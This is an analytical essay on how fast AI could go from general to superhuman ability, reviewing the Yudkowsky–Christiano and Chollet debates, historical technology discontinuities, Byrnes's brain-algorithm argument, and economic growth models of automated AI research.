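Chollet argued that a mind can be intelligent only in a particular setting, with a body, an upbringing and a culture that suit it. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. A brilliant child born 10,000 years ago would have learned no writing and met few intellectual challenges. Even today, people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world. He concluded that a superhuman brain would not by itself bring superhuman power. In his view civilisation, rather than any single mind, develops AI and has long been improving itself.

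Yudkowsky usually tests such arguments by asking whether they would also rule out the gap between people and chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but that doesn't mean no human could. Differences between people don't limit AI either, because all human brains share one basic design. Einstein's brain, for example, wasn't a hundred times larger than average or 10,000 times faster.

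He also gave examples of one player beating the combined effort of many. Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, started with only the rules of Go and, after three days of playing against itself, surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

These examples show that a single mind can sometimes outdo a whole culture. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AlphaGo Zero could generate all the experience it needed. Chollet's argument is stronger where experience has to come from patients, customers or laboratories, as Kelly pointed out.

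Chollet's other main claim was that science advances at a linear pace even though the effort and tools behind it keep growing. He thought physics progressed about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, and that mathematics was advancing no faster than in 1920. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and specialise more narrowly, and coordination gets harder. He expected AI research to meet similar bottlenecks. Yudkowsky replied that world output has grown exponentially despite such obstacles. He broadly accepted the claim about recent science but blamed human bureaucracy, which he thought would not hinder a single AI.

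Whether physics made equal progress in two half-centuries depends on the scale used to measure it, and the same is true of intelligence. Even if Chollet is right that progress is linear, it could still be fast. Suppose each step forward takes twice as much research as the one before. If research effort doubles every 20 years, science advances one step every 20 years. If AI made effort double every six months, science would advance one step every six months, for as long as the doubling lasted. Progress would be linear in both cases but forty times faster in the second.

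Mathematics no longer fits Chollet's description well. In the autumn of 2026, AI helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis within about two months. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize problems, and mathematicians had solved only one in the 26 years since the prizes were announced.

Chollet also wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that if researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had to use ordinary computers, AI would advance about 50 times faster. By Amdahl's law, that assumes thinking takes up about 98 percent of the time in AI research. He gave no data for this, and if the share were 50 percent, AI would advance only about twice as fast.

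### Does a weaker version always come first?

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in a long written exchange. They disagreed most about what would happen before superintelligence.

Paul Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that can do almost as much. If one system could transform itself in a day, an earlier system could have transformed itself in a month, and would have done it first. He also expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and saw no reason for this to happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds.

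Yudkowsky accepted that nearly every breakthrough has precursors but denied that the precursors have nearly as much effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but none flew at a fifth of its speed. No cryptocurrency handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. Chimpanzees share most of the brain structures of humans but have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon.

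He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, whose course depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons and each produces an average of 0.999 new ones, only about 45 are left after 10,000 generations. If the average is 1.001, there are about 22 billion. A 0.2 percent change in the average therefore separates a reaction that dies out from one that explodes. Christiano can reply that developers would notice AI doing more and more of the research long before it did all of it, because people would still be doing the rest.

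Christiano argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful, so he expected AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly. He also thought big jumps mostly happen where few people have invested. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, seemed sudden, for example, partly because a large laboratory had taken on a problem that mostly individual programmers had worked on before. Yudkowsky answered that major inventions often come from a neglected corner of a busy field, and that we at least know from evolution that a small change to a brain can bring many new abilities at once.

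Their expectations differed on several points:

| Topic | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| AI coding assistants | Steady improvement, with OpenAI's Codex perhaps earning under $10 million a year at first and then doubling yearly | Neither five years of stagnation nor a huge leap within two would surprise him much |
| Investment | Probably trillions of dollars before superintelligence | Close to ruled out |
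| World economy | Very likely to grow by 10 percent in some year first | Possible, but he expected it to stay near its trend |
| AI research | AI automates it gradually | AI won't do all of it before the world ends |

AI itself has since developed mostly as Christiano described. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes AI as getting "a bit more useful every month for years". Christiano also expected AI to double the pace of AI research at some point, then perhaps double it again within six months and once more within the next three. The outside estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled fits the first of these doublings, at least at one company.

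His prediction about competition was less accurate. He expected the chip maker Nvidia to lose its large profit margins as rivals caught up, but it became one of the most valuable companies in the world. This matters because his argument relies on competition to stop any one developer from getting far ahead.

Smooth progress so far is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, which allowed for it. Suppose five smooth years were 80 percent likely on Christiano's view and 50 percent likely on Yudkowsky's. Seeing them should multiply the odds in favour of Christiano's view by only 1.6. As Christiano complained at the time, someone who predicts little in advance also can't claim much credit when events turn out as they hoped.

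The economy could provide a clearer test. World output is still growing at roughly its usual rate. If superintelligence arrives by 2029, there will be little time for world output to double over four years first, as Christiano predicted. He would then have been right that AI improves gradually, but Yudkowsky would have been right that the economy shows little sign of superintelligence before it arrives.

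### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts has tried to replace hand-picked examples with a survey. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) covers 37 technological trends, including the size of ships and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers measured each jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce it:

size of jump in years = (new record − level expected from the old trend) / old rate of progress per year

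A new vehicle that beat the expected record speed by 20 knots would be 100 years ahead of the trend if the record had been rising by 0.2 knots a year, but only 10 years ahead if it had been rising by 2 knots a year.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts 88 jumps from 63 events, and 39 of the jumps were large. There are more jumps than events because one event can affect several measures. Ten events clearly produced jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate, five clearly produced jumps of between ten and a hundred years, and the other 48 caused less clear-cut departures from a trend.

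Some inventions have produced centuries' worth of progress at once. According to *Historic trends in technological progress*, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, advanced the speed of sending a short message by 2,085 years at the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts (2015) estimates that the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was a 351-year jump in carrying a military payload across the Atlantic, and that the first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957, was a jump of about 500 years. But famous inventions don't always produce such jumps. AI Impacts found that penicillin caused no jump of more than ten years in the trend for American deaths from syphilis.

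Sudden jumps happen, but the survey doesn't give us a probability of one in AI. The researchers mostly chose cases that looked likely to contain jumps, so the true rate across all technologies must be lower. The results also depend on how they extended the old trend. Ship size seems to have jumped many times if earlier growth was linear or exponential, but not if it was already accelerating in a particular way. A jump on one measure may also change little at first. The 1858 cable, for example, failed within weeks, and a lasting connection didn't come until 1866.

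AI could become superintelligent within two years of AGI without any single jump large enough for AI Impacts to count. The length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, has doubled about every seven months since 2019, so ten years of progress is about 17 doublings. To count as a ten-year jump, a new model would have to complete tasks more than 100,000 times longer than expected. If it were expected to complete tasks that take one hour, it would have to complete tasks that take roughly seventy years of full-time work.

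### Steam engines and nuclear reactors

People have also built and improved machines before they understood the principles behind them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines by 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. The French engineer Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first real theory of how such engines turn heat into work until 1824, and physicists completed the basic laws of thermodynamics decades later.

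Engineers therefore improved steam engines for more than a century by trial, measurement and partial understanding. What they lacked was a way to know how much better an engine could get. Carnot's work led to a formula for the highest possible efficiency:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature)

An engine working between 100°C and 20°C (373 and 293 degrees above absolute zero) can turn at most about 21 percent of the heat it takes in into work, however well it is designed. A theory of intelligence might reveal a similar limit for AI, or show that the limit is very high.

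Steam power also improved itself in a loose sense, since engines drained the mines that supplied their coal. That feedback took decades to change the economy. Hanson cites records of the best locomotives as an example of how most technology advances. The locomotives' performance improved somewhat unevenly, but the largest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement.

Nuclear power came about in the opposite order, with the theory before the working machine. Physicists identified fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, at the end of 1938. By December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team had built the first reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago. As Yudkowsky recounts, Fermi calculated in advance that the reaction would sustain itself between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. When it did, each neutron produced 1.0006 new neutrons on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes.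 It doubled that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced an average of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Fermi knew about the delay and could shut the pile down. Someone who had kept adding uranium, expecting the earlier readings to continue, would have had no warning. The first atomic bomb followed less than three years later. A critic responding to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that the bomb's suddenness came from physics, because nuclear material holds about a million times more energy than the same weight of chemical explosive. But early nuclear bombs were comparable to ordinary ones in explosive power per dollar.

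AI development is much closer to that of steam power. Developers train large models, measure the results and keep what works. They can forecast some measures, such as pretraining loss, without knowing why a model reasons as it does. The history of steam is evidence against the view that a technology can't advance quickly until someone understands it. It is also a reason to doubt confident forecasts, because Watt couldn't have calculated the limits of his engine. Whether self-improving AI would behave like steam power or like a reactor is a separate question. Physicists could use theory to work out how uranium would behave, but people may have to build self-improving AI and observe it to find out.

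### Byrnes: the missing algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that today's language models will never reach superintelligence, and that it will come instead from a simpler, far more efficient kind of AI that has yet to be discovered. He accepts that nobody understands how general intelligence works, which sceptics cite as a reason to doubt forecasts of fast takeoff. Byrnes sees it as a reason to expect a fast takeoff, because researchers could gain the missing understanding all at once.

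Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. He thinks most human intelligence comes from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome. People with the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah later invented farming, computers and rockets. Scientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a program that can do what it does. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack.

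He then makes three guesses about what would follow its discovery:

- **Computing power.** Training an AI of human ability would take about a thousandth of what developers used for the largest models of 2022. That is roughly 2 × 10²² operations, which would cost about $13,000 at a price that one commenter gives.
- **Research.** Getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario.
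- **Time.** The same step would take between zero and two years. A single training run might even cover all of it.

The last two guesses depend on a difference in how the systems learn. Language models become useful quickly by imitating people, but Byrnes thinks imitation won't take them far beyond existing human knowledge. An AI that learned like a brain would have to work most things out for itself. Reaching human level would be hard, but he expects the same method to go well beyond it with little extra work, as happened with AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be low, so takeoff would be fast even if AI did none of the research.

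Byrnes answers several objections, including that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare but points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians have since proved it with AI's help, which supports his point that a long search can succeed but weakens the case for his low opinion of language models as researchers.

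That opinion matters for his reply to another objection, that language models would discover the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes expected them to remain tools comparable to a search engine or a programming library. The Navier–Stokes proof makes that look like a large underestimate. He also said it might not matter who discovers the algorithm, since his main concern is what happens afterwards. But if AI systems become strong researchers before the algorithm is found, the world will already have changed a great deal, and superintelligence will be less likely to appear from the small, obscure project he pictures.

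Commenters on the essay raised harder problems. One argued, much as Christiano had, that a clumsy version of the new algorithm would come first. In this critic's account, someone could train a weaker system in a large data centre, and use it to automate much of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip. The same critic noted that the core of today's language models is simple enough to fit in a 30-page guide, yet developers needed many years to make them as good as they are.

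The critic also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. Computers took years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. In Go, getting from a skilled amateur to far above the best professional probably took 30 to 300 times as much computing power. The critic expects general AI to improve more slowly, by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, the same improvement of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power. A developer might not have that much available, especially if the first version already filled a large data centre.

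Another comment argued that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that were each useful on their own, because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps at the time. There might be twenty such parts, and developers who had found only some of them would have a partly capable AI for years. Someone else replied that people copying a finished steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last part is in place. Byrnes answered that a half-finished version of the algorithm would do less than existing language models can, so hardly anyone would pay attention to it until it was nearly complete.

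This answer explains how steady technical progress could still surprise almost everyone. But it assumes that developers couldn't combine the unfinished algorithm with a language model and get something useful earlier. Byrnes thinks adding imitation would hinder the new system and his critics think it would help, but nobody can test this without the algorithm.

But perhaps nothing so important is missing. One commenter quotes Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience, as saying that AI models have already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Several different language model designs now perform about equally well, which could mean that scale matters more than any single insight.

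Someone who believes that nobody understands general intelligence can't dismiss Byrnes's scenario, because we would have to understand general intelligence to rule out a much better algorithm. But we would also have to understand it to know that only 0 to 30 person-years separate the first impressive version of such an algorithm from superintelligence.

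## What growth models show and what they assume

Byrnes's figure of 0 to 30 person-years is a guess about an algorithm nobody has found. Economists who model recursive self-improvement start instead from existing AI software and measurable quantities, and most don't try to define intelligence. They track software efficiency, which doubles when an AI needs half as much computing power to do the same work, and estimate how much research each doubling takes. More efficient software also enlarges the research workforce, because a company can run more AIs doing research on the same chips. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the research gets harder, and otherwise slows down.

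### The basic result

The simplest model relates software efficiency, S, to R, the total amount of research done so far:

S = R^r

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency (S) doubles when total research (R) doubles once. If r is 2, doubling total research doubles efficiency twice. If r is 0.5, total research has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed. The amount of research done each month is then proportional to S, because S determines how many AI researchers the chips can run. To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, so the time needed changes by a factor of

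2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling of S therefore multiplies its growth rate by the inverse, 2^(1 − 1/r). This factor is above 1 if r is above 1, so progress speeds up, and below 1 if r is below 1, so progress slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Research per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
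|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69× | 1.35× | 87 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 2× | 1× | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78× | 0.89× | 2 months | 38 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. At r = 1.2, an infinite series of doublings would take 6 / (1 − 0.891), or about 55 months, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency.

Ideas become harder to find in every row of the table. Even at r = 1.2, each doubling takes 78 percent more research than the last, and progress speeds up only because the number of AI researchers grows by 100 percent. In *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), according to Smith's summary, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has required more research spending than the last. They also fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI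 research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. This conclusion is a reason to expect a lower r, but it rules out acceleration only if r is below 1.

Thorstad's example of computer chips illustrates the difference. Research effort grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, or about four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, as Moore's law says, it doubled about 21 times in that time. That puts r for chips at around 5, although ideas were clearly getting harder to find. People did much of the research, and better chips didn't create more people, so chip progress didn't turn into runaway growth.

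Many published models use a more detailed equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dS/dt = δ × L^λ × S^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers, δ is their productivity, and the exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 41 percent. In this version r equals λ/β and the threshold is still 1, but duplication makes the acceleration gentler. With r at 1.2 and λ at 0.5, the doublings take about 107 months in total instead of 55.

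### Fast progress without acceleration

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how fast it is at the start. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the two with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they fade. Progress can still be rapid when the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

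Automating research could make the starting speed very high. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a policy briefing, says that only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Research might not speed up nearly as much, because these added researchers would duplicate one another's work and share the same chips. But if it became only 13 times faster, the first doubling would take two weeks instead of six months. Ten doublings would then take about two years at r = 0.7, even though each would be slower than the last. That is less than the 38 months that ten doublings take at r = 1.2 when the first takes six months.

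A sceptic who shows that r is below 1 shows that progress would eventually slow, but doesn't rule out a takeoff of a year or two. The forecast then depends on how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over, and on the number of doublings between AGI and superintelligence, a number nobody has measured.

### How long each round takes

The formula treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before using it for research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, examined what difference this delay makes. He calls the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time".

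Suppose a system with ability A gains A² in each round of improvement. Starting from 1, its ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If each round takes six months, those five rounds take two and a half years, and ability remains finite after any number of rounds. If the system instead improves continuously under the same rule, its ability becomes infinite after six months.

This is why Ord's model allows infinite growth only if the rounds shrink rapidly towards zero. If the nth round takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), about 12,000 rounds fit into ten years, but the total time still grows without limit. If the rounds shrink fast enough, even a fixed gain per round produces infinite growth.

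Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the model stayed the same. Designing a better first stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He therefore expects growth to accelerate while automation shortens the generations, continue at a high but steady rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off as the system approaches some limit.

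Like the fixed delay in the earlier example, a minimum length for each round matters little for takeoffs of a few years. For example, if r is 1.2 and efficiency doubles in every round, a three-month minimum lengthens the first ten doublings from 38 months to about 40.

Ord also concludes that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out that growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the process. For example, if the monthly growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and so on, growth would look explosive but never become infinite. An r above 1 today is only limited evidence for an explosion, because r could change.

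### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates for some time, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the first rate from software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science, and the second using the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which would put r above 1. They concluded that the first AI able to automate all AI research could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, even with a fixed stock of chips.

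*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 1. It assumes that efficiency triples each year, meaning that a given result needs a third as much computing power as the year before. It also assumes that research effort has roughly tripled each year, because staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and chip capacity about 3.3-fold.

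This leaves r almost exactly on the threshold, where small errors matter most, and the errors aren't small. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of efficiency growth, and the last column below shows the r that each implies if research effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, small models | 1.5× | 0.4 |
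| First stage of training, largest models | 2.5× | 0.8 |
| First stage of training, 2024 estimate | 3× | 1.0 |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10× | 2.1 |

Part of this range arises because the estimates measure different things. An estimate that covers only the first stage of training misses improvements from reinforcement learning, which now account for much of what models can do. The growth of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months, so effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold a year. The method also assumes steady growth, which is doubtful given the acceleration measured at some companies in 2026.

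Another objection is that the improvements may not have come from research in the sense the models assume. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers may be able to gain from better filtering of training text only once. If other gains came from data that companies bought from human experts, more AI researchers wouldn't necessarily produce more such gains, though AI might learn to create the data itself.

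The value of r can also change. Responding to complaints that AI takes only the low-hanging fruit, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. Some kinds of improvement also have a limit. Software that already runs at half the maximum speed a chip allows can become at most twice as fast. And if AI can improve only one of two equally expensive steps in training, making that step a million times cheaper cuts the total cost by slightly less than half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that AI progress is likely to come in "growth spurts", which end when the parts that AI can't improve limit further progress.

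### The feedback loop before full automation

The basic model assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. That can't be true while people still do much of the research, because more efficient software doesn't add people. To cover this case, let p be the number of times research effort doubles when efficiency doubles once. Progress can then keep accelerating without outside help only if

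r × p > 1

The left side is the strength of the feedback loop. In the basic model p is 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated p in two steps, using Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Each doubling of computing power has raised a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself when r is 1, research effort therefore has to double with every 4.5-point gain, which they express as a rise of about 15 percent per point.

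They then compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the threshold, those 16 points would have brought about 3.6 doublings of research effort, a roughly twelvefold increase. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity from a more recent model, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. Even fourfold is only two doublings, or about 9 percent per point. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and where two of the nine authors work, found reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers. If r is 1, these figures give the following results:

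| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Strength of the loop | How many times stronger it would need to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 0.14 | 7 |
| 2× | 0.28 | 4 |
| 4× | 0.56 | 2 |
| 12× | 1 | – |

All these productivity figures probably overstate the effect on research. Research effort also depends on computing power, so a fourfold gain for engineers doesn't increase it fourfold.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) used this model and concluded that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If so, the figures above imply that AI had raised research effort by only about 30 to 60 percent over those 16 points. Naam expects AI to improve very quickly compared with nearly any other technology, but he sees no evidence of a coming explosion. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his conclusion.

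These estimates are averages over more than a year, but the condition depends on what the latest improvement adds. The early points may have added almost nothing, because the first coding agents didn't clearly help engineers. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each would have added about 17 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing. In a July note (METR, 2026), two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

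Naam also disagrees with Eth and Davidson less than their conclusions suggest. Naam's multiple describes a loop in which people still do much of the work, while Eth and Davidson ask what happens once AI does all of it. Automating the remaining steps would raise p, possibly to 1 or higher, so a loop that is five times too weak in 2026 could become self-sustaining without any change in r. How likely that is depends on how soon AI can do those steps and whether a lack of chips then slows the research.

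### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10 percent to final training runs. If software improvements increase the number of AI researchers while the supply of chips stays fixed, the researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

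Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that research depends on labour, L, and computing power, K, that the two have equal weight, and that both are 1 today. A standard formula for the resulting research effort is

effort = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K. The table shows what happens if labour grows and computing power doesn't.

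| σ | 10× labour | 100× labour | 1,000× labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 266× | none |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips, is 2, clever researchers can largely make up for missing chips, for example by choosing better experiments. If σ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers only double the effective research effort. Amdahl's law gives the same result for a project that is half thinking and half waiting, if only the thinking gets faster.

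Whether a growth model counts computing power as a research input can reverse its result without any change in the data. Suppose that each year efficiency triples, the number of researchers doubles and computing power grows 3.3-fold. A forecaster who counts only researchers gets an r of about 1.6 and predicts that automated research will accelerate. A second forecaster gives researchers and computing power equal weight, with σ at 1, so effort grows about 2.6-fold a year and r is about 1.2. But on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 41 percent. That makes p 0.5 and the strength of the loop (r times p) about 0.6, so the second forecaster predicts that progress will slow down.

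Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If each experiment needs half as much computing power after a doubling, the same chips can run twice as many. Both inputs then double, p returns to 1, and the second forecaster also predicts acceleration. They add that training runs could get shorter as software improves.

The crux is whether experiments on small models remain useful. If they reliably predict what will work in large models, better software will let researchers run more tests. But some methods that work well in a small model fail in a large one. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the latest ones, and the latest models keep using as much computing power as the company can afford, better software won't increase the number of tests they can run.

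Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. They could do so fairly easily in the basic version of the model, but not in the version that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced models. Data on four companies over ten years aren't enough to choose between the two versions. Whitfill explained in a forum comment that the analysis starts from an AI that can completely replace a human researcher, and that substantial self-improvement might begin before such an AI exists.

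Some software improvements may also need larger training runs to pay off. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work is the source of the estimates of 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold yearly gains, found that algorithms had improved more for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which a model's capability equals T × S or T × T, whichever is smaller, where T is the computing power used in training and S is the quality of the software. If T is 100 and S is 50, capability is 5,000. Raising S to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but raising it even to a million adds nothing more until the company gets more chips. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation for the finding about large models, which is that developers expected to have more computing power every year and so had little reason to look for methods that work without it.

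A shortage of chips may also be temporary. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two further feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. Companies already spend revenue from better models on more computing power. These loops are slower than one that runs entirely in software, because they require new factories and power stations. They could sustain an acceleration over several years, but are unlikely to drive one that happens within a few months.

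An AI company could learn a good deal about σ by giving some teams extra researchers, some extra computing power and some both, and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment and a cheaper version in which AI agents replace the extra researchers. They also suggest that companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make in each case.

### From efficiency to general ability

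A company could use a thousandfold gain in efficiency to run 1,000 times as many copies of an AI that is no smarter than before. Ord therefore says that a model like the basic one describes an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks it may give a lower bound on progress, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter whenever that helped more. But the model has no term for how hard it would be to make AI smarter.

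Adding a benchmark index such as Epoch's partly fills the gap and avoids one problem with measuring intelligence. If Epoch doubled every score, each doubling of efficiency would add 9 points instead of 4.5, but each point would add about half as much to research effort, so the strength of the loop would be the same. That strength depends on the effect of efficiency on research effort, which the index only helps to estimate. Brock's objection that intelligence has no scale with equal intervals therefore doesn't undermine the estimate of p, provided both effects, of efficiency on scores and of scores on research effort, are measured over the same range of scores.

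That solves the problem for AI research but not for general ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, but it could still spread. They describe a narrow system that discovers how to make AI learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

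An index can go to infinity even if general ability does not. An AI that completes 99 percent of its tasks fails once in 100 tasks on average, and one that completes 99.9 percent fails once in 1,000. At 100 percent, the average number of tasks between failures is infinite, but the AI has only become perfectly reliable at that kind of task. Ord notes that time horizons behave similarly. An AI could have an infinite time horizon on today's software tests and still be unable to learn new skills on the job.

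Better AI may not be better at improving AI, either. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on self-improving systems, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that a fixed training method can produce a series of better models without getting better itself. The growth models assume that AI gets better at research as it becomes more capable. That has been true so far, but someone has to check it for each new generation.

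Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, calls the step from automated AI research to general superintelligence "almost the default story of AI progress". He observes that the industry has moved from seeking general intelligence to the narrower targets of coding and AI research. No growth model includes a measurement that supports the step from automated AI research to superintelligence. Most either assume it or leave it open, as the model with narrow and broad capabilities does.

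The doubt argument is therefore fairly strong against one forecast but weak against forecasts of whether AI research will accelerate. Those require r, p and the length of a round, but not a model of general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues say that "the returns to intelligence" are poorly understood, but that it may be possible to measure how capabilities affect research without fully understanding them. The estimates are poor mainly because AI companies publish little about their spending and experiments, and a theory of intelligence wouldn't fix that.

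A forecast of superintelligence also requires an estimate of how much general ability a given gain in efficiency would bring. If the past relationship held, a thousandfold gain would add about 45 points to a model's score on Epoch's index, nearly three times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. An AI with that score might be far better than any person at nearly every mental task. Or it might be nearly perfect at everything the benchmarks test but still unable to run a company or a clinical trial. Nobody has measured how the index relates to ability at such tasks above the human level, and a good theory of general intelligence would be the obvious place to look for that relationship. Without such a theory, both people who forecast fast takeoff and people who are confident that such an AI would fall short have to guess.

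## What controlled tests of AI research ability show

How much a better AI adds to research effort is one of the least certain numbers in the growth models. Cunningham and colleagues had to rely mostly on workers' estimates of their own productivity. Experimenters can check such estimates, at least for small pieces of research, by deciding who gets which AI, setting the task and measuring the result.

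### Trials with software developers

In the best-known trial, programmers badly misjudged how much AI was helping them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

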